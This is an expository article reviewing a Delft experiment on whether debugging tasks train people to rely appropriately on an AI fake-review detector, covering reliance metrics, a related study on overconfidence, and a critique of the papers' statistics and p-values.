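# Debugging tasks as training for appropriate reliance on AI: the experiment by Gaole He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju

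## Appropriate reliance on AI advice, and how it was measured and taught before the experiment

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested whether an exercise in finding and correcting an AI adviser's mistakes helps people use its advice better. In their experiment with 234 participants, the exercise did not help. People followed the AI less afterwards and scored slightly worse.

Gaole He, Abri Bharos and Ujwal Gadiraju all worked at Delft University of Technology. Bharos (2022) first proposed using debugging tasks as training in a Delft thesis also called *To Err Is AI!*. Gaole He and Gadiraju study how people decide when to rely on AI. Their paper *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), published a year before the experiment, examined people who overrate their own competence and so turn down good advice. Gadiraju had also co-written a study of first impressions of AI advisers.

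The exercise was supposed to teach what researchers call appropriate reliance: following AI advice when it is right and keeping one's own answer when the advice is wrong. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

### Why people with an AI adviser fall short of it

Someone who always follows an adviser that is right 80% of the time will score 80%, but people who also use their own judgement often score lower. In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (2021), Han Liu, Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan cite a dozen studies that found this pattern, in tasks as different as predicting reoffending, spotting fake reviews and predicting low blood oxygen. People did better with AI assistance than alone, but they seldom did better than the AI by itself.

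The shortfall comes from people overriding the AI's advice. Rejecting advice helps only when the AI is wrong, which is rare if the AI is accurate. People have to pick out those few errors from a much larger number of correct answers, usually in a task that is already hard for them.

One remedy is to tell people how accurate the AI is. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach reported large randomized experiments in which people's trust was affected by both the accuracy they were told and the accuracy they saw in use. But a published accuracy figure describes performance on test data, which is normally of the same kind as the training data. Models tend to do worse on unfamiliar data, as Liu and colleagues stress, and the published figure doesn't show how much worse.

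For example, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) trained models to tell genuine reviews of 20 Chicago hotels from reviews by paid writers who had only imagined a stay. The imagined reviews tended to name the city where a real guest would name a specific place, so "Chicago" became a sign of deception. In a review of a New York hotel, the same word may be part of a comparison, and the rule can fail. Even on familiar data, an accuracy of 86% is an average and doesn't show which 14% of the answers are wrong.

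In three randomized experiments, reported in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin found that people who were given no accuracy figure for a model judged it by how often it agreed with them on tasks where they felt confident. How well this works depends on how justified their confidence is, because someone who is confident but wrong will underrate a good model.

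Explanations are the other standard remedy. For text, they often use colour to highlight the words that pushed the AI towards its answer. Gaole He and colleagues point out that checking an explanation takes some knowledge of AI and of the subject, which most laypeople lack. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, from November 2026, supports this. Plain-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. Yet participants rejected wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. Participants seem to have followed the AI a little more whether it was right or wrong, which raises the score whenever the AI is mostly right.

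### Measuring reliance

A final answer that matches the AI's advice is weak evidence that a person relied on it, because they might have given the same answer anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* for a two-stage decision, in which the participant answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and gives a final answer.

Two common measures of reliance do not depend on whether the participant or the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the AI's answer.

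To bring correctness in, Schemmer and colleagues set aside every case where the first answer already matched the advice. In a yes/no task that leaves four patterns:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (under-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
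| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Incorrect AI reliance (over-reliance) |

RAIR (relative positive AI reliance) is the share of initially wrong answers that the person corrected when the AI was right. RSR (relative positive self-reliance) is the share of initially right answers that the person kept when the AI was wrong. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each.

In an invented example of how the measures work, a person does ten yes/no tasks with an AI that is right on eight of them. The person's first answer is wrong on three of those eight. On the two tasks the AI gets wrong, the person's first answer is right once and wrong once. The person therefore disagrees with the AI four times, and switches to its answer once, correctly. The table compares this with two simpler policies that start from the same first answers.

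| Behaviour | Agreement fraction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Switches once, correctly | 0.7 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/1 | 0.7 |
| Always follows the AI | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |

The RSR of 1 is based on a single task, and it would have been 0 if the person had adopted the AI's answer there too. RSR is undefined for a person whose initial answers were wrong on both tasks the AI got wrong. In the Delft experiment, He and colleagues also set their AI to be right on eight tasks in every batch of ten, so each participant's RSR for a batch came from at most two tasks.

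Schemmer and colleagues had avoided the problem by choosing 16 hotel reviews on which their AI was wrong half the time, which made its advice no more accurate than chance. Among their 199 analysed participants, text highlights raised RAIR from about 30% to 39%, while RSR did not differ significantly (72% against 69%). The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples came with higher RAIR and lower RSR, so a gain on one ratio means little without checking the other. Researchers have not settled on this pair of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, counts three main approaches and finds limited research on their validity across domains.

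The example also shows how independence can lower accuracy when the AI is the better judge. The person who switches once keeps the only correct initial answer that the AI's advice contradicts, but still gets fewer answers right than someone who copies the AI, because they also reject two correct pieces of advice.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relation for yes/no decisions. How often a person goes along with the AI fixes only a range of possible scores. With an AI that is right 80% of the time and a person who agrees with it 70% of the time, accuracy can fall anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on which advice the person rejects. If the person cannot tell right advice from wrong, the expected accuracy is

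(0.7 × 0.8) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.62.

For such a person, every extra rejection lowers the expected score. Anyone who agrees with this AI less than 60% of the time cannot score higher than it does, however well they choose which answers to override.

Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that researchers should report reliance and accuracy together, since opposite behaviours can produce the same improvement. In one of their hypothetical cases, the AI is right 70% of the time and people's accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. This can happen if people agree with the AI less but choose as well as possible which advice to override, or if they agree with it far more and choose their few overrides as badly as possible. The analysis concerns advice that arrives together with the task, but the arithmetic uses only final answers, so it also applies to two-stage decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that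 the two-stage method may lead people to cling to their first guess, and that many real decisions involve no separate first guess.

### What earlier training had achieved

The closest forerunner of the Delft exercise was the set of tutorials that Lai and colleagues built from patterns in their models for detecting deceptive reviews. They ran three experiments with 480 online participants each. In the first, some participants read guidelines (for instance, deceptive reviews tend to use more superlatives and genuine ones more spatial detail), some worked through ten example reviews with text highlights, some did both, and a control group had no training. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help. All the trained groups did better than the control group, with around 60% accuracy, but only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples produced statistically significant gains. The model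 behind the tutorials was 86% accurate. Despite the modest gain, 74% of the trained participants called the training useful.

In the second experiment, everyone took a tutorial, and most groups also saw help on the reviews they were judging. Highlights showing which answer each word supported raised accuracy to about 70%, and adding the model's answer did not improve it significantly further. In the third experiment, everyone saw highlights but the training varied, and the trained participants again did better.

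So training could help modestly. But these experiments measured accuracy, and the first gave participants no advice to accept or reject, so they don't show whether a tutorial teaches people when to distrust an AI. The tutorials were also poorly suited to teaching that, because the model had classified all ten example reviews correctly and participants never saw it fail in training. Lai and colleagues thought the tutorials had failed to establish proper trust, and recommended that future ones show a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

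Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin came closer to that aim with short lessons on the limits of machine learning. *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) compared how people relied on a model for data that resembled its training data and for data that did not. People relied on it more for the unfamiliar data, where it was less accurate. A warning that performance can differ between kinds of data reduced this over-reliance, while charts of the data and of the model's performance did not. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (2022) then varied the form and scope of the lesson. A suitable tutorial reduced over-reliance on unfamiliar cases among people who were good at the task themselves, but not among people who were weak at it, who presumably most need to know when to rely on the AI.

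### What happens when people see an AI fail

A lesson on an AI's weaknesses has to show some of them, and earlier research suggested that this could make people less willing to rely on the AI. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let some participants watch an algorithm make forecasts before choosing whether to tie their bonus to its forecasts or a human's. These participants were less confident in the algorithm and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The paper's title became the usual name for this loss of confidence after seeing an algorithm err.

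Trust and reliance also depend on when people see an AI perform well or badly. Suzanne Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, in *Second Chance for a First Impression?* (2021), had people search for housing in three sessions over a week, with an AI recommender whose accuracy varied between groups and sessions. Trust changed slowly and was strongly influenced by the first impression. Mahsan Nourani and colleagues, in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI Systems* (2021), had participants use an AI tool to check cooking videos against kitchen rules, and varied whether they saw its strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw the strengths first made more errors by following the tool. Those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated it and relied more on themselves, which led to fewer mistakes in that task but would lead to more with an AI that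 is clearly the better judge.

### Debugging as a way to learn

Gaole He and colleagues took their method from work on repairing models. For *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Todd Kulesza and colleagues built a message-sorting program that showed users which words had led to each prediction and let them change how much those words counted. Compared with users of a conventional program, their participants understood the system 52% better and corrected its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. In 2021, Piyawat Lertvittayakumjorn and Francesca Toni surveyed work of this kind on language models in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. Typically, a person inspects the model's explanations and points out the bad reasons, and the developers use that feedback to improve the model.

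He, Bharos and Gadiraju kept the inspection but left the model unchanged. They hoped the exercise would instead teach participants that neither the advice nor the highlights are always reliable.

Using debugging as training is a reasonable idea, but fake-review detection is a harder setting for it. In 2020, Lai and colleagues distinguished tasks where a model imitates human judgement from tasks where it picks up patterns that people do not know. They thought explanations could serve debugging in the first kind, such as recognising objects, where people know the right answer and can immediately spot a bad reason. Fake-review detection belongs to the second kind. When Lai and colleagues interviewed students who had studied the highlighted examples, all twelve were confused about why particular words counted as signs of deception. Participants who have to correct such highlights have little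 knowledge of their own to draw on, so He and colleagues supplied written guidelines and used their own adjusted highlights as the answer key.

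## The 2023 study of people who overestimate their own competence

In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He, Gadiraju and Lucie Kuiper, then a master's student at Delft, tested whether people reject good AI advice because they overestimate their own ability. They called this overestimate an illusion of competence.

The idea comes from the Dunning-Kruger effect, the reported tendency of low performers to overestimate their own performance. The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning described it in 1999, after testing people on logic, grammar and humour. They argued that people who lack a skill also lack the knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes. If the same holds for people with an AI adviser, those who most need the advice will be the most likely to ignore it.

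### Who relied on the AI, and who did not

In the study, 249 online participants answered multiple-choice logic questions. One question describes a physician who notes that doctors in one country prescribe less ulcer medicine than doctors in two others of similar population, and concludes that the country has fewer ulcers. Participants pick the statement that would most strengthen this argument. They answered every question in two stages and earned £0.10 for each correct final answer.

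The study had two batches of six questions, with four more in between. The researchers scripted the AI's advice to be right on four of the six questions in each batch. Kuiper's master's thesis, *Knowing Better Than the AI* (2022), which covers the same participants, gives their accuracy before advice as 41.4%, so they could benefit from advice that was right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy rose to 56.9% with the advice.

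The study had a two-by-two design. Half of the participants got a tutorial during the middle four questions, and half saw explanations, which highlighted the five stretches of text that a trained model had weighted most heavily. The explanations made no significant difference to reliance or accuracy.

After each batch, participants estimated how many of the six questions they had got right with the AI's help. The researchers subtracted the actual score from the estimate and sorted people by the result. These are the averages for the first batch, before anyone had seen the tutorial:

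| Measure | Overestimated (101 people) | Accurate (76) | Underestimated (72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Switch fraction | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| RAIR | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| RSR | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

When participants disagreed with the AI, overestimators switched to its answer about a third of the time, and everyone else about half the time. The researchers concluded that overestimating their own competence leads people to rely too little on the AI, which lowers their accuracy. They also found the usual Dunning-Kruger pattern, with 73% of the lowest-scoring quarter overestimating their score, against 11% of the highest-scoring quarter.

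The way participants were sorted produces much of this result. A participant counts as an overestimator when their actual score is below their estimate, which happens most easily when they score badly. RAIR and RSR are calculated from the same six answers as the score, so a run of bad luck lowers all three and makes the participant more likely to count as an overestimator.

The people who overestimated their own competence had the lowest RSR of the three groups. The illusion of competence explains this result least well, because people with too much faith in their own judgement should at least keep their right answers when the AI is wrong, which would give them a high RSR.

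That number is weak evidence either way, since it is based on two questions per person, as Kuiper acknowledges. RSR is also undefined for anyone who first answered both questions wrong. The test statistics in the thesis are nevertheless consistent with a comparison that includes everyone, so the analysis probably gave these people an RSR of zero. If so, a low RSR may partly reflect how few answers people knew at the start.

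The causation could also be reversed. Rejecting good advice lowers a person's score, and if their estimate of it doesn't fall too, they end up overestimating themselves.

Still, luck alone doesn't seem to explain the difference in reliance. Among people who took the tutorial, those who had overestimated themselves in the first batch agreed with the AI on 57% of the second batch, compared with 70% for those who had underestimated themselves. Luck in the first batch can't explain a gap in the second, and by a rough calculation this gap is about 2.6 times its standard error. Overestimators probably do rely on the AI less, but the study can't show that an inflated view of their own ability is the reason.

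### The dispute over the Dunning-Kruger effect

Psychologists have argued about the same problem for two decades. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include many people who were unlucky that day. Their estimates of their own scores reflect how they usually do, and so look too high. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of a group picked for extreme results to get more ordinary ones next time. Krueger and Mueller argued that it could produce the Dunning-Kruger effect by itself. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) explain the pattern by the limits of the scale, since someone who scores close to zero has almost no room to guess too low.

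Defenders point to evidence that luck doesn't easily explain. *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* reviews the exchange and cites two of Kruger and Dunning's original studies, along with later work by Joyce Ehrlinger and colleagues. In one of the original studies, training people in the skill also made their self-estimates more accurate, as the double-burden account would predict.

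*Skill and self-knowledge* measured skill on a separate block of trials, so that the same luck could not affect both skill and estimation error. Less skilled people still overestimated their scores more (a correlation of about −0.4). But differences in self-insight explained almost none of this pattern, and their small contribution was in the opposite direction. So the pattern seems real, but the double burden is a doubtful explanation for it.

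### The tutorial

The researchers designed the tutorial to show overconfident people their mistakes. It had four questions of middling difficulty, and the AI's advice was wrong on two of them. On each question:

1. The participant answered alone.
2. The AI's advice appeared, and the participant gave a final answer.
3. If the final answer was right, a screen confirmed it.
4. If it was wrong, a feedback page showed the correct answer beside the participant's choice and the AI's advice. A handwritten explanation gave the reason the correct answer was right and the reason the chosen one was wrong.

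Everyone else answered the same four questions without feedback.

The researchers then looked at the 87 tutored people whose first estimates had been off. Their miscalibration (the absolute gap between estimated and actual score) fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. The 50 overestimators improved a little, with accuracy rising from 0.46 to 0.51, RAIR from 0.24 to 0.36 and RSR from 0.29 to 0.52. None of these gains met the study's threshold of p < 0.0125, which was strict because the study tested four hypotheses. The 37 underestimators got much worse. Their accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, RAIR from 0.68 to 0.45 and RSR from 0.72 to 0.30, and all three drops were significant.

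This is also roughly what would happen if the tutorial did nothing. If everyone had an even chance of answering each of six questions correctly and estimated a score of three, about a third would score above three by luck and count as underestimators, with an average accuracy of 73%. Another third would score below three and count as overestimators, averaging 27%. On the next six questions, both groups would average 50%. Their miscalibration would also fall, from 1.36 questions to 0.94, the same proportional drop as in the study.

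In her thesis, Kuiper compares people whose first estimates were off and who had the tutorial with those who had no tutorial, a comparison the conference paper leaves out. Miscalibration fell by 0.53 of a question with the tutorial and by 0.47 without it, a difference well within chance (p = 0.76). The paper's abstract calls the tutorial "highly effective" at correcting self-assessment, but Kuiper writes that the improvement may have come from general learning, and her comparison gives little reason to credit the tutorial.

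Kuiper's comparison pools overestimators and underestimators, so it doesn't show whether the tutorial harmed the underestimators. That would require a comparison with underestimators who didn't get the tutorial, which neither document reports. The researchers put their data online, so this comparison should be easy to run.

*Knowing About Knowing* also reports that accuracy rose most among overestimators whose self-assessment gap shrank most (a correlation of −0.77), and attributes 59% of the gain to better self-assessment. But the gap is the estimate minus the score, so it shrinks automatically if a person's score rises and their estimate stays the same. A strong correlation was therefore likely whatever effect the tutorial had.

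Across all 249 participants, the tutorial had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch. The researchers suggested that its benefit to overestimators and its harm to underestimators had cancelled out. Most of the non-significant differences were in the direction of less reliance. Among people whose first estimates were wrong, RAIR was 0.40 with the tutorial and 0.52 without it. Tutored participants also finished with significantly lower trust in the AI (3.02 against 3.32 on a five-point scale), though Kuiper gives no starting level for the untutored group. If the tutorial had any effect, it may have made people slightly more wary of the AI.

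### Why the underestimators got worse

The researchers offered two explanations for the underestimators' decline. The tutorial may have taught them that they were better than they had thought, leading them to overcorrect and believe they were better than the AI. Or they may have lost confidence in the AI after seeing it make mistakes, as in algorithm aversion.

Both explanations imply that underestimators followed the AI less after the tutorial, but their agreement fraction went from 0.68 to 0.70 and their switch fraction from 0.47 to 0.48. They became worse at choosing when to follow it. The fall in RSR means that they kept fewer right answers when the AI's advice was wrong, whereas people who had grown overconfident or suspicious of the AI should have kept more. Regression to the mean is a simpler explanation for most of the decline. It doesn't explain why their RSR ended up below the overestimators',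 but with two relevant questions per person, that difference could easily be noise.

The researchers recommended, based on these results, that future training show people the strengths as well as the weaknesses of both themselves and the AI. Lai and colleagues had already called for this for the AI, and the Delft group extended it to the person. The advice is sensible, because a lesson that shows only failures can't teach people when to follow an adviser. But the study didn't test such a tutorial, and the tutorial it did use may not have caused the harm that prompted the recommendation.

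### How people judge their own work when an AI has helped

Another weakness of the self-estimates is that participants were judging answers they had given after seeing the AI's advice, so a high estimate could reflect trust in the AI as easily as confidence in themselves.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked people to estimate their own performance and the AI's separately. They had 246 people use ChatGPT on 20 logic questions from the American law school admission test. On average, participants thought they had scored 16.5 but had scored 13.0. They guessed that they would have scored 11.6 without ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT alone would have scored 17.7. ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7, and a large earlier sample of people working without AI had averaged 9.5. So participants seem to have overestimated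 their own unaided score by about two questions and ChatGPT's by about four.

Most of them also relied heavily on the AI, with 59% describing something close to copying its answers. Overestimation accompanied heavy reliance in this study, but too little reliance in the Delft study. Overestimating an AI-assisted score is therefore a poor guide to whether a person will rely on AI too much or too little.

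In the statistical model that Fernandes and colleagues fitted, the Dunning-Kruger pattern disappeared when people used AI, although a simple comparison showed that the lowest-scoring quarter still overestimated themselves more than the highest-scoring quarter. One likely reason the pattern disappeared is that people who copy the same adviser get similar scores, so there is less difference in skill for them to misjudge.

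In their second experiment, with 452 people, they offered extra pay for accurate estimates and added a group without AI. People with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions and people without it by 3.9. The title of Aalto University's announcement, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, is therefore hard to defend on the raw scores.

Koch (2026), in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, discusses the Delft study alongside this one and argues that AI help weakens the link between how good people's work looks and how well they understand it. On this view, misjudgements can lead to over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on where people get their confidence. This explanation fits both studies, but Koch accepts the Delft result without addressing the problem of sorting people by their scores.

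Other recent work casts some doubt on a general tendency for people to overestimate their own competence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question test and on average guessed too low, by 0.93 questions in the group without AI and 0.53 in the group with ordinary AI help. The differences between the study's five groups were not significant. People may misjudge the tool more than themselves. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5, and using it made their later guesses worse.

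Judging their own competence more accurately may not help people perform better either. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, compared three ways for a language model to help students. Explanations framed as coming from the student's future self brought perceived and actual understanding closest together, but students learned most from guided hints. Similarly, in the first batch of the Delft study, people who judged their scores exactly right did worse than those who guessed too low.

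## The debugging experiment: design and results

The experiment began as Bharos's master's project, which he completed in December 2022. Gaole He, Bharos and Gadiraju presented it in an eight-page paper at the ACM Hypertext conference in September 2024, and put a longer version with more of the statistics online. The write-up of the master's project and both versions of the paper describe the same 234 participants, but their p-values differ, and the published ones are easy to misread.

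### Judging hotel reviews

Participants judged whether ten hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, did eight middle tasks that differed between groups, and then judged ten more reviews.

Participants judged each of the twenty main reviews in two stages and rated their confidence at both. The AI's advice came with ten words coloured in the review. Participants never learned whether they had been right or how accurate the AI was. After each set of ten reviews, they estimated how many the AI had got right and how many they had got right themselves with its help.

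The AI was BERT, a Google language model that the researchers had trained further on the public collection of hotel reviews used by Lai and colleagues. The coloured words came from LIME, a method that estimates how much each word affected the model's prediction by removing words in many combinations and measuring how the prediction changes. Green words pointed to a genuine review and red words to a deceptive one, and a deeper colour meant a stronger effect.

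Participants could also open a page of written guidelines, again from Lai and colleagues. Besides the advice on superlatives and spatial detail, the guidelines described deceptive reviews as more emotional, with more verbs and more focus on things outside the hotel, such as a husband or a business trip. They also warned about phrases like "what a lovely day!"

He, Bharos and Gadiraju tested the twenty reviews on ten people and used the results to split them into two sets of ten meant to be equally hard. Ten people is a small sample, but each participant saw the two sets in random order, so any remaining difference in difficulty should mostly cancel out.

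The researchers recruited 324 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded 90 who failed attention checks. One check was a review whose last sentence told the reader which answer to select. Participants earned £3.80, plus £0.05 for each correct final answer on the main reviews, but no bonus for the debugging tasks. The researchers had expected the study to take half an hour, but it took 51 minutes on average, which lowered basic pay from £7.60 an hour to about £4.50. Bharos lists low pay among the reasons participants may not have committed fully to a demanding exercise.

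### The debugging exercise

In a debugging task, the participant saw the AI's answer and its highlights from the start. The task then went as follows:

1. The participant read the review and looked for highlighted words with the wrong colour.
2. Clicking on a word opened a panel with five labels: deceptive, somewhat deceptive, neutral, somewhat genuine and genuine. The participant could choose a new one.
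3. The participant judged whether the AI's answer was right.
4. A feedback screen showed whether the AI had been right, and listed the highlights that the participant should have changed but had not.

Gaole He and colleagues reproduce one of these feedback screens. The participant had spotted that the AI's answer was wrong but had missed five highlights. The AI had marked all five words as deceptive, but "Hotel", "Monaco" and "I" were labelled on the screen as neutral, and "When" and "the" as only somewhat deceptive.

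The example shows that participants could learn little from some of the corrections. The screen showed no reason for any correction beyond the context, and none of the guidelines mentions "when" or "the". Bharos acknowledges that the researchers may have made mistakes in their answer key, especially where the model's patterns were obscure.

The researchers varied the quality of the AI's advice and its highlights to show that both can fail. They called highlights informative if the highlights and the guidelines together made the right answer easy to find. Four of the eight tasks had informative highlights, and the AI's advice was right on two of those four and on two of the other four.

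The researchers picked the tasks by hand for their highlights but chose at random which tasks would come with correct advice. They took the reviews from the model's own training data, where a model like this normally makes few mistakes, so they may have inserted some of the wrong answers themselves. If so, participants were sometimes correcting highlights that had little to do with the answer the highlights were supposed to explain.

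The AI was therefore right on only 50% of the debugging tasks, compared with 80% of the main reviews. Gaole He and colleagues chose this gap deliberately, because they wanted the exercise to develop a critical attitude rather than inform people about how well the AI performed. They also wanted to avoid revealing the 80% figure, since knowing it could have changed how much people relied on the AI. The lower setting did keep that figure hidden. But the feedback showed whether the AI was right on each task, so anyone who kept count would have put its accuracy at 50%, which was far too low for the ten reviews that followed.

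### The four groups

The researchers divided participants into four groups, which differed only in the eight middle tasks:

| Group | People | Middle tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 57 | The same eight reviews as ordinary two-stage tasks, without feedback |
| Random order | 59 | Debugging, in random order |
| Good to bad | 60 | Debugging, with the AI's best work first |
| Bad to good | 58 | Debugging, with the AI's worst work first |

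The good-to-bad group started with right advice and informative highlights, then saw right advice with uninformative highlights, wrong advice with informative highlights, and finally wrong advice with uninformative highlights. The bad-to-good group did the tasks in reverse order. The researchers assumed that right advice with uninformative highlights would make a better impression than wrong advice with informative ones, because earlier research had found that the public cares more about an AI's accuracy than about being able to interpret it.

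Participants rated the debugging exercise as mentally demanding and effortful, but not very frustrating. The ratings did not differ significantly with the order of the tasks.

### Estimates of the AI's performance

He and colleagues tested three hypotheses:

1. The exercise would improve people's estimates of the AI's performance, both overall and on individual reviews.
2. It would make their reliance on the AI more appropriate.
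3. The order of the debugging tasks would affect how appropriately they relied on it.

Because there were three hypotheses, the researchers divided the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by three and required p < 0.017.

The results did not support the first hypothesis. The AI had been right on eight reviews in each set, but participants in all four groups put it at 5.81 on average after the first set and 5.79 after the second. In the three debugging groups, the average estimates changed as follows:

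| Group | Before the exercise | After the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 6.05 | 5.97 |
| Good to bad | 5.92 | 6.07 |
| Bad to good | 6.00 | 5.64 |

None of the debugging groups became significantly better or worse at estimating the AI's score. Participants estimated their own scores much more accurately. On average, they thought they had got 6.64 reviews right in the first set and 6.44 in the second, and their actual average across both was about 6.4. So they believed they were doing better than the AI mostly because they underrated the AI. The good-to-bad group became significantly less accurate at estimating their own scores after the exercise.

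For individual reviews, the researchers counted the correct final answers that a participant had rated "very confident". The exercise made no significant difference to this number either. This count is a crude measure of how well people judge the AI, since it leaves out both confident mistakes and correct answers given with moderate confidence.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration*, Gaole He (2025) later described both the 2023 tutorial and the debugging exercise as effective in calibrating people's perception of competence. These results contradict his description of the debugging exercise.

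### Reliance and accuracy

Reliance did not become more appropriate either. The table gives the averages before and after the exercise, with the p-values from Bharos's thesis:

| Measure | All debugging groups (177 people) | p | Bad-to-good group (58 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.67 → 0.63 | .004 | 0.68 → 0.63 | .059 |
| Agreement fraction | 0.68 → 0.66 | .207 | 0.71 → 0.66 | .058 |
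| Switch fraction | 0.34 → 0.28 | .093 | 0.39 → 0.29 | .042 |
| RAIR | 0.38 → 0.30 | .039 | 0.43 → 0.29 | .010 |
| RSR | 0.64 → 0.61 | .528 | 0.59 → 0.61 | .921 |

Of these changes, only the fall in accuracy across the debugging groups and the fall in RAIR in the bad-to-good group are significant at the 0.017 threshold. RAIR also fell across all the debugging groups, but that fall (p = 0.039) would have been significant only at the usual threshold. The overall falls in agreement and switching could easily be due to chance.

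The changes were also small. The fall in accuracy means that ten people judging ten reviews each would give about four fewer correct answers in total. Participants initially disagreed with the AI on nearly five reviews in each set, as roughly calculated from the averages, so the lower switch fraction means those ten people would switch about three fewer times in total.

The researchers followed up both significant results with a Mann-Whitney test, which confirmed the fall in accuracy but not the fall in RAIR. The test is designed to compare two separate groups and doesn't account for the same people having given both sets of answers. That usually makes it less sensitive to a change within people, so the failure to confirm the fall in RAIR is only mild evidence against it.

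A bigger problem is the number of tests. The 0.017 threshold allows for three hypotheses, but the researchers tested the second one twenty times, using five measures for the debugging groups together and for each group separately. Dividing 0.05 by twenty gives a threshold of 0.0025, which neither result would pass. This correction is strict because the measures overlap, but under it the accuracy result looks reasonably solid and the RAIR result looks doubtful. The RAIR result is the only significant evidence for the decrease in reliance that the paper's abstract reports.

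Participants rated their trust in the AI in a questionnaire after each set, and these ratings fell slightly but not significantly. He et al. take this to suggest that the exercise can calibrate reliance and estimates of the AI's performance without directly changing trust. The ratings can't support that conclusion, because the exercise improved neither reliance nor the estimates.

Their data on confidence are more informative about why appropriate reliance is hard in this task. Across both sets of reviews, participants became more confident when the AI agreed with their first answer (by 0.38 points on the five-point scale) and less confident when it disagreed (by 0.42). When they rejected the AI's advice, their loss of confidence hardly depended on who was right. Their confidence fell by 0.48 points when they were wrong to reject the advice and by 0.41 when they were right.

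### Why the paper marks p-values of .998 and .995 as significant

In the longer version of the paper, He and colleagues give different p-values for the two significant results, .998 for accuracy and .995 for RAIR in the bad-to-good group. Gaole He repeats both in his dissertation, but they look like errors. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect, so a significant result should have a p-value close to zero.

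The likely explanation is that Bharos used two-sided tests, which look for a change in either direction, while the later tests were one-sided and looked only for the improvement that the researchers had predicted. If a measure moves in the opposite direction, its one-sided p-value is one minus half of the two-sided value:

1 − 0.004/2 = 0.998

1 − 0.010/2 = 0.995

If a measure moves in the predicted direction, the one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one. One or other of these two conversions reproduces all 32 p-values for the first two hypotheses, allowing for rounding. These include the .992 that the conference paper marks as significant, for the good-to-bad group's estimates of their own scores, which got worse. Bharos gives .016 for the same result.

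The test statistics fit this explanation too. The researchers used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's changes by size and adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. For accuracy, the statistic is 3,659 in the thesis and 6,494 in the longer paper. These add up to 10,153, the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 142, so they appear to be the two rank totals, one for rises and one for falls, among the 142 people whose accuracy changed.

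So the marked values indicate significant changes, but in the opposite direction to the prediction. The researchers also describe the change in accuracy as a significant drop. The two-sided values are the right ones to quote, because a one-sided test for improvement isn't designed to establish a decline. The researchers published their data and code in February 2025 as *User Interaction Dataset for Hypertext 2024 paper "To Err Is AI!"*, so anyone can rerun the tests.

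### The order of the debugging tasks

The third hypothesis also failed. Gaole He and colleagues compared all four groups on their reliance in the second set of reviews and on how much it had changed since the first, and found no significant difference in either. They had planned a sample size that would give them an 80% chance of detecting a moderate difference between four groups, so the experiment could have missed a small one.

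They nevertheless saw signs that a bad first impression did harm, since the bad-to-good group's reliance fell most clearly. But that group also started higher. Before the exercise, when every group had done the same thing, its RAIR was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for the debugging groups combined. After the exercise, its averages were within 0.01 of the combined averages on all five measures, so people who saw the AI's worst work first ended up relying on it about as much as the other debugging participants. Their larger fall may just reflect a chance difference at the start.

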